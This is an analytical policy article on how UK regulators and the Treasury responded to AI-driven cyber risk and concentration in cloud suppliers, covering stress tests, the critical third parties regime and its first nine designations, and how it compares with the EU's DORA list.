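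Nine months later, in its July 2026 financial stability report, the Bank described "a significant increase" in the risks from cyber and operational weaknesses, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). The most advanced models, known as frontier AI, were increasingly able to find and exploit flaws in software. MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026) reported that the Bank told firms to act on a statement about these models that it had issued in May with the FCA and others.

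The main change is in how long firms have to fix software flaws. When a software company releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it. A bank may need days or weeks to check that the fix will not break something else, and that delay becomes dangerous if AI can produce a working attack within hours. UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, read the July report as a warning that frontier AI could shorten the time firms have to deal with such flaws.

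Hedgeweek reported the Bank's view that firms would probably have to upgrade software more often, which could itself disrupt services. A bank that installs every fix immediately is safer from hackers but more likely to cause its own outage, so a regulator that tests for only one of these dangers could push firms towards the other.

Yong, of the Bank for International Settlements, wrote in *When machines attack* (2026) that frontier models can find critical weaknesses and carry out complex attacks on their own, reducing the skill, time and money an attacker needs. They can also help firms find flaws sooner and respond to attacks faster. Which side gains more will depend partly on whether banks can get the best models and know how to use them.

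In July the Bank set up the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum for financial firms with access to these models. Regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre also take part. One of its publications, the Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, covers how to design a harness (the software around a model that controls what it can access and do) so that firms can use AI safely for cyber defence. The forum gives firms practical help quickly, but smaller firms without access to the models have to rely on what it publishes.

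Bailey told the G20 group of large economies that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", as Fitzgerald reported in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026). By the autumn, 88% of the firms that responded to research by the Bank and the FCA expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

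### The tests planned for 2027

In November the Bank finally set a date and named a test for one of Breeden's promises. The 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to disruption and restore their services, and how the disruption could affect financial stability.

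The Bank was also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. This could matter as much as the stress test, because CBEST tests a firm's real systems, while firms in a stress test mostly explain how they would respond. The authorities had scheduled an exercise for December 2026 to practise coordinating their own response to several frontier AI incidents at once. In October, an industry group had already rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider.

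The Bank, the PRA and the FCA were consulting until 26 February 2027 on guidance about managing cyber risk. Although they thought the danger had grown most in this area, they were keeping to their general approach, as the guidance explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new rules.

Together these plans largely address the Committee's concern about AI-enabled cyber-attacks. They came ten months after its report, and the first stress test with an AI scenario will come later still. The threat had grown sharply in the meantime, so the MPs' recommendation may have had little influence on the decision.

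The plans do much less about market shocks. A test of how quickly banks restore their services will not show whether their trading models would all sell at the same moment, even though an attack that stopped payments could frighten investors. In October 2026, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that turmoil caused by AI was among the options for the next system-wide exercise, but Bloomberg's sources said the Bank had made no decision.

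Even if the Bank quickly chose AI for its next system-wide exercise and started in mid-2027, firms would probably not see the findings until the second half of 2028. The first exercise lasted about 17 months, and the second will have taken more than a year.

The Bank could run a smaller test of AI trading sooner. It already uses "desktop" system-wide stress tests to monitor the market for UK government bonds, in which its staff estimate how firms would behave without running a full exercise. For AI trading, staff could draw on the findings of Project Logos and put a short set of questions to the largest trading firms. This would be less reliable than a full test because it would rest partly on guesses about firms' models, but it would show whether those models were similar enough to justify running one.

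## Bringing AI and cloud suppliers under oversight

Financial firms can rehearse for the failure of a cloud provider, but only the provider can make that failure less likely. The Committee's third recommendation was therefore that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. By early December the Treasury had designated nine companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but none whose main business is building AI models.

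### Why the regulators needed new powers

A bank that rents computing power from Amazon is responsible for managing the risk. It can keep back-ups, negotiate its contract and plan a move to another supplier. But it cannot see how many of its competitors depend on the same data centre, and even a large bank is a minor customer of Amazon. Until 2023 the regulators had to work largely through the banks. They could ask a bank about its supplier, but could not set resilience rules for the supplier.

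The FPC began monitoring this danger in 2017 and focused particularly on cloud providers from 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In 2021 it concluded that firms' growing reliance on a few suppliers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly. The government announced plans for an oversight regime in 2022, and Parliament created it in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The regulators consulted on rules in December 2023, published the final rules in November 2024 and brought them into force on 1 January 2025.

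The rules applied to no company until the Treasury designated one, which it first did in July 2026, five years after the FPC's conclusion and 18 months after the rules took effect. The authorities had seen the danger early and done most of the difficult work of building the regime, so "wait and see" is a poor description of that work. It better fits the last stage, when all that remained was to choose which companies to include.

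### What the regulators can demand

Designation does not make a supplier an authorised financial firm, as the regulators said in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Bank, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee only its "systemic" services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system, so Amazon's retail business, for example, is outside their oversight.

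The supplier must follow six fundamental rules, which Out-Law News' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* compares to the high-level principles for regulated firms. They require it to act with integrity, skill and prudence, manage its risks, organise its affairs responsibly and be open with the regulators. More detailed requirements cover areas such as cyber-security, changes to systems, the supplier's own suppliers and what happens when a service ends.

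A designated supplier must identify the people, technology and other companies that each systemic service depends on. It must also test whether it could keep the service running through a severe disruption, assess its own compliance regularly and report major incidents, as Tech Monitor noted. A newly designated supplier has three months to send the regulators an interim self-assessment, so the first four companies were due to send theirs by mid-October 2026. Banks that use the service should also get more information, particularly during an incident.

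The regulators can demand documents, commission a report from an independent expert and take enforcement action, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. A designated supplier has to answer the regulators' questions, which partly addresses the difficulty Mutton described of knowing when a model had changed.

The regulators can publicly censure a supplier or limit the services it provides, but they cannot fine it. At most, they could stop a company from serving financial firms at all. They are very unlikely to do that to Amazon or Microsoft, because cutting dozens of banks off from their cloud provider would cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent. Censure is a more credible threat, because customers choose a cloud company for its reliability and those outside finance would notice too. But the regime is probably useful mostly because it gives regulators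 information before anything goes wrong.

### How the Treasury designates a company

Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it thinks a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use them.

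Both factors matter. The failure of a company that runs the payroll for 300 banks would mostly mean that bank staff got paid late, while the failure of one that handles instant payments for only 20 banks could leave millions of people unable to pay for things.

The process usually begins when the regulators send the Treasury a recommendation. If officials think it has merit, they write to the supplier to explain the procedure and invite formal representations, normally within three months. The supplier can argue that it does not meet the test or that the authorities have misunderstood one of its services. The Treasury must also consult the regulators and may consult other departments.

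Ministers then weigh the evidence, and the Treasury generally expects to decide within another three months. If it decides to bring the supplier under oversight, the Treasury tells the supplier which of its services count as material and makes regulations that name the company. Neither House of Parliament debates or approves the regulations. James Fairburn, one of the Treasury officials at the November 2025 hearing, told the Treasury Committee that the process would take about six months once the Treasury began engaging with a supplier.

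The regulations name a company, but the regulators oversee only its material services, and they review from time to time which services are material. They can therefore extend their oversight to another of Amazon's services without the Treasury designating Amazon again.

### What the concentration figures measure

To show how far firms relied on the same suppliers, Jonathan Hall of the FPC told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the top three suppliers accounted for almost 75% of cloud services, 45% of models and about 30% of data. He was rounding results from a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, which put the shares at 73%, 44% and 33%.

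The survey had asked firms which outside companies they used for AI, and the percentages are shares of all the mentions those companies received. If 100 firms each named two cloud providers, there would be 200 mentions, and the three most popular companies would have 146 of them. The figures don't show how much a firm spent with each supplier, or whether it used the supplier for important work such as payments or for something minor.

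Hillier used the first figure more loosely in November, when she told Rigby that the top three provided 73% of cloud services in the UK. Rigby replied that cloud was not the same as AI, which was a fair distinction, although the figure almost certainly came from a survey about AI. Hillier's broader point still holds, because the Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of the UK cloud market, measured by customer spending.

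The lower figure for models may understate how much firms depend on a few companies. Suppose three banks use AI models from three different developers, and all three models run in Amazon's data centres. A survey of model suppliers would show three separate suppliers, but an outage at Amazon could stop all three models at once.

To decide whether a supplier meets the legal test, the Treasury needs to know what would stop working if the supplier failed, how quickly firms could switch and whether customers would be harmed in the meantime. It cannot tell that from any of these percentages. Still, Bobby Dean had a point when he told officials that some of the candidates were "strikingly obvious to the public".

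### The outage of 20 October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a fault in an automated system at Amazon Web Services left one of its main databases in northern Virginia without a working internet address. Other Amazon services that relied on the database then failed. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their accounts, and so did people trying to reach the tax authority, HMRC. A fault in Virginia can affect a British company that keeps its data in London, because some of the services the company uses depend on systems in Virginia.

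Hillier wrote to Rigby the same day to ask why the Treasury had not designated Amazon or any other large technology company. Rigby replied on 29 October, and the Committee published her letter on the morning she gave evidence.

The companies had not been holding up designation, at least in public. Dean reminded Rigby that Amazon Web Services had told the Committee on 9 October, before the outage, that it expected to become a critical third party, and that Google Cloud had said the same. He said of the delay, "You cannot be happy with that." Rigby said the Treasury had engaged well with a number of companies and expected some designations.

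She also said the UK already monitored operational incidents carefully and that the authorities had responded to the outage in their usual way. But she accepted that Parliament had created the regime because "something more is needed".

It is hard to know how much designation would have helped on the day. The fault lay in Amazon's software, and a regulator in London would not have found it. But designation would already have required Amazon to work out which services for British banks depended on Virginia, test what would happen if those services failed, and tell the regulators and the banks promptly when they did. The banks might have recovered sooner, or known in advance which services to back up elsewhere. Designation would not have helped HMRC, because the regime covers only services to the financial sector, as Catherine McCloskey, the other Treasury official, pointed out.

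Hillier asked whether any part of the Treasury could find out where financial firms kept their data. The department had spent three years preparing to oversee cloud providers, but Rigby said only that she would be "very, very surprised" if it could not, and agreed to confirm this in writing.

### Who could start the process

Dame Harriett Baldwin asked Rigby whether the Treasury was assessing any companies. Rigby said that naming them would be "commercially and market sensitive". Baldwin replied that she did not want names, only to know whether the process was under way for any company. Fairburn would not say whether the Treasury had received any recommendations, and said the Treasury would not comment on the process until it had made its first designation.

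There is good reason to keep the names confidential, because a company's share price might move on news that it faced new regulation, and the Treasury might yet decide against designating it. That reason does not really apply to the number of recommendations, which would have revealed nothing about any particular company.

Fairburn then explained that the Treasury first receives a recommendation from the regulators. Baldwin asked whether this meant that the Treasury could not initiate the process itself, and Fairburn answered, "That is right." If so, the Treasury could be blamed for the delay only if it had received a recommendation and not acted on it, and because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether it had.

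Rigby was less sure. When Dean asked whether the government should be able to act sooner, she said there was "potential for that" and passed the question to Fairburn, who described the benefits of the regulators' advice. At the end of the discussion, Hillier said she had now received confirmation that nothing in the Act stopped the Treasury from starting a designation, provided it consulted. When she asked whether her understanding was correct, Fairburn said, "We should check."

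Hillier was right. In its March 2024 guidance, HM Treasury wrote that it generally expected to act on the regulators' recommendations but could also designate a company without one. Rigby wrote to the Committee again on 13 November. According to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026), MPs wrote in their January report that the Treasury could begin the process unilaterally and consult afterwards.

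Fairburn was probably describing the normal procedure and overstated it under questioning. That procedure is sensible, because the regulators know much more than the Treasury about which services banks cannot do without. But the mistake mattered because the MPs wanted to establish who could have moved faster. The Treasury could have asked the regulators for a recommendation on Amazon at any time after the Act came into force, or started without one.

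### The replies of April 2026

In the replies that the Treasury Committee published on 16 April 2026, the Treasury said it expected to make its first designation decisions that year. It did not promise that these would include the major AI and cloud providers. A decision could also be a refusal, so the Treasury had not committed itself to designating any provider.

Breeden answered the part of the recommendation addressed to the FPC. She wrote that preparations were advancing and that Treasury officials were gathering the evidence they needed, as the Bank had reported in December 2025. She said the FPC would keep monitoring how the authorities implemented the regime and whether it reduced the risks. The MPs had also asked the FPC to use its power of recommendation if the Treasury remained slow. Breeden did not say whether the FPC would do so, or how long it would wait.

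Hillier said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia". Her impatience was understandable, given the public record. The rules had been in force for more than 15 months, two of the most likely candidates had said they expected to be designated, and the Treasury had told Parliament almost nothing about its progress.

The Treasury was probably further along than it appeared. It announced its first designations on 10 July, so if it took the usual six months, it had begun the formal process in about January. In April it would have been considering, or still receiving, the companies' representations. If a minister had promised then to designate the major cloud providers, they could have argued in court that the consultation was a sham. This would explain why the Treasury avoided the commitment the MPs wanted, though it did not give this reason at the hearing.

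### The nine companies

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the designated companies as Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. Amazon said it would comply with all applicable regulations, and Google was confident that the framework could improve resilience if the authorities implemented it well.

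Rachel Blake, who had replaced Rigby as Economic Secretary, announced them. She had questioned the academics at the Committee's hearing in June 2025.

Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* connects the designations with the October outage and the Committee's report. The timing suggests that the outage and the letters that followed it had more influence than the report. The Treasury was already gathering evidence in December, and if it had started the process after the report on 20 January, it would have had to work slightly faster than usual to finish by 10 July. But ministers had known since February 2025 that the Committee was examining AI in finance, so the inquiry may have influenced them long before the report.

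On 17 November the Treasury designated five more companies as critical third parties: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026). This second group shows that the authorities were considering more than cloud computing. Bottomline and Form3 provide payments technology, Broadridge processes transactions for investment firms, and Bloomberg supplies data and terminals to traders.

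BlackRock is the world's largest asset manager, but the authorities were interested in the technology it sells to other investors. Its Aladdin system helps them measure portfolio risk and manage trades. If Aladdin failed during a market panic, many funds might be unable to see what they held or needed to sell.

Form3 gave a useful example of resilience. It runs its payment services on several companies' clouds at once, so that payments should continue if one of them fails. This costs more than using a single cloud, and a bank with older software may find it difficult to copy. It also doesn't protect against a mistake in Form3's own software, which would run on all the clouds.

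The Treasury expects the number of designations to stay small, though the law sets no limit. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes designation as a rolling programme, with more companies to follow as the risks change.

### How far the designations cover AI

The Treasury met the MPs' request on cloud providers more than five months before their deadline. It is less clear whether it met their request on AI providers, because most of the large cloud companies are also AI companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to AI models through their clouds, including other developers' models.

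Those AI services fall under the regulators' oversight only if they count as systemic. The FCA's *Critical third parties* lists the designated companies and the dates, but not which of their services the regulators oversee. So a bank that uses one of Google's models through Google Cloud cannot tell from the public list whether the regime covers the model, the data centre it runs in, or both.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the nine. Breeden had written in April that the Treasury could designate a supplier of AI services if its failure would threaten financial stability, but it is unclear whether any AI developer met that test in 2026.

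At the start of the year, the case for designating an AI developer was probably not strong enough. The FPC found in March that firms made little use of advanced AI in core decisions. Losing an AI assistant for a day would slow a bank's staff down, but losing its cloud provider could leave customers unable to pay. On that evidence, the Treasury was right to begin with cloud providers. The case for designating a developer will get stronger as firms give AI agents more important work. Of the firms that completed the 2026 survey, 80% had already deployed some agents.

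The regulators may be able to address risks from some developers indirectly, because a designated supplier has to manage risks from companies its systemic services depend on. If the regulators decided that Amazon's service for running AI models was systemic, Amazon would have to consider what would happen if a developer withdrew its model or changed it without warning. But many firms also buy directly from developers, and Amazon has no control over those sales.

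Even full designation would address only some of the ways AI can go wrong, because the regime is mainly about keeping services running. It suits cases where a model stops responding, and its requirements on changing systems should help when an update makes a model unreliable. It does much less about herding among trading models, which can all sell at once without any service failing or being disrupted. Similarly, the regulators can now ask BlackRock how it would keep Aladdin running, but they would need a market stress test to examine what happens if investors all react in the same way to the risks Aladdin shows them.

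### The EU's list of 19

The European Union acted sooner on the same problem. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply in January 2025, the same month as the UK's rules. In November 2025, two weeks after Rigby gave evidence, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named 19 critical suppliers. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* reports that they included the big cloud companies, Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services.

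The EU had a full list of critical suppliers eight months before the UK designated its first four. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) compared the two when the UK designations came out.

The EU authorities had two practical advantages. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and the authorities collected these registers in spring 2025, so they could compare thousands of contracts and see which suppliers appeared repeatedly. The UK regulators had only proposed a comparable register in December 2024. The EU authorities had also published a timetable early in 2025, so suppliers knew when to expect a decision and everyone else could hold the authorities to that date. Suppliers had six weeks to object, half the time the Treasury usually allows.

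The UK approach gives regulators more power over fewer companies than the EU's does. UK regulators can make binding rules for a designated supplier and direct it to act. Under DORA, the lead supervisor of a critical supplier can inspect it, make recommendations, and impose daily penalties if it refuses to hand over information, but the supplier may decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why. This difference is a reason for the UK to take some care in choosing which suppliers to designate.

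The EU's list also contained no company whose main business is building AI models. This suggests that in 2025 neither the UK nor the EU authorities thought firms depended on such a company enough to make it critical.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Bloomberg are on both the UK and EU lists. On 12 January 2026 the UK and EU authorities signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing suppliers, according to Mondaq's *EU/UK financial regulators collaborate on oversight of critical ICT third party providers*. Sharing information should spare companies from answering the same questions twice. It should also help the UK regulators, who may find it difficult to oversee systems in Virginia or Dublin on their own. After Bloomberg was designated in November, its European director, Constantin Cotzias, said that "a coherent global approach will be key".

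### Reasons for the delay

The authorities gave several reasons for taking their time, but offered none as a full explanation. Fairburn said the Treasury benefited from the regulators' expert advice on which services were critical. The Bank said officials were still gathering evidence. The Treasury emphasised that designation had to be proportionate and that companies had a right to put their case. Rigby pointed to the monitoring already in place.

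The monitoring explains why she was not alarmed, but she agreed that it was not enough, so it does not explain why no supplier had been designated. The other reasons explain only the six months that each designation takes, which leaves the year before that unexplained. The regulators had published their final rules in November 2024, and by then the FPC had been watching cloud providers for six years. They very likely knew well before the end of 2025 that British banks relied on Amazon and Microsoft.

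The rest is inference, but the lack of a complete register of firms' suppliers probably slowed the regulators down, because the Treasury needed evidence about particular services that would stand up to a legal challenge. This explains the delay over companies like Broadridge, whose importance is less obvious, better than it explains the delay over Amazon.

Changes of minister may have contributed. Hillier noted in November 2025 that Rigby was the third Economic Secretary in just over 18 months. Blake had taken over by July 2026. Each would have needed time to learn about a technical regime with little public appeal.

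The government was also trying to cut the cost of regulation and attract investment from American technology companies, so ministers may not have been eager to make those companies the first to come under a new regime. This motive is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. No witness mentioned it, and Amazon and Google showed no sign of resisting.

Funding the oversight may have been another difficulty. On 24 November 2026, four months after oversight began, the regulators asked for views on how to recover its cost (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). The consultation runs until 19 January 2027. The Treasury made nine designations before the regulators had settled the question, so it cannot have been a decisive obstacle. The timing suggests, though, that the authorities had not finished preparing when they published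 the rules.

The simplest explanation for the delay is that no one had to hurry. The 2023 Act set no deadline for the first designation, and the Treasury normally waited for recommendations it did not legally need. The outage made the delay embarrassing, and within nine months the Treasury had designated four critical third parties.

The Treasury could easily repeat the delay with AI developers. If it follows its usual process, a developer it first approaches in December 2026 will not come under oversight until about June 2027, and by then firms may have given its agents much more work. The regulators could start collecting the evidence now by asking the largest banks which important services would stop if a developer's models became unavailable for a day, and how long the models would take to replace.
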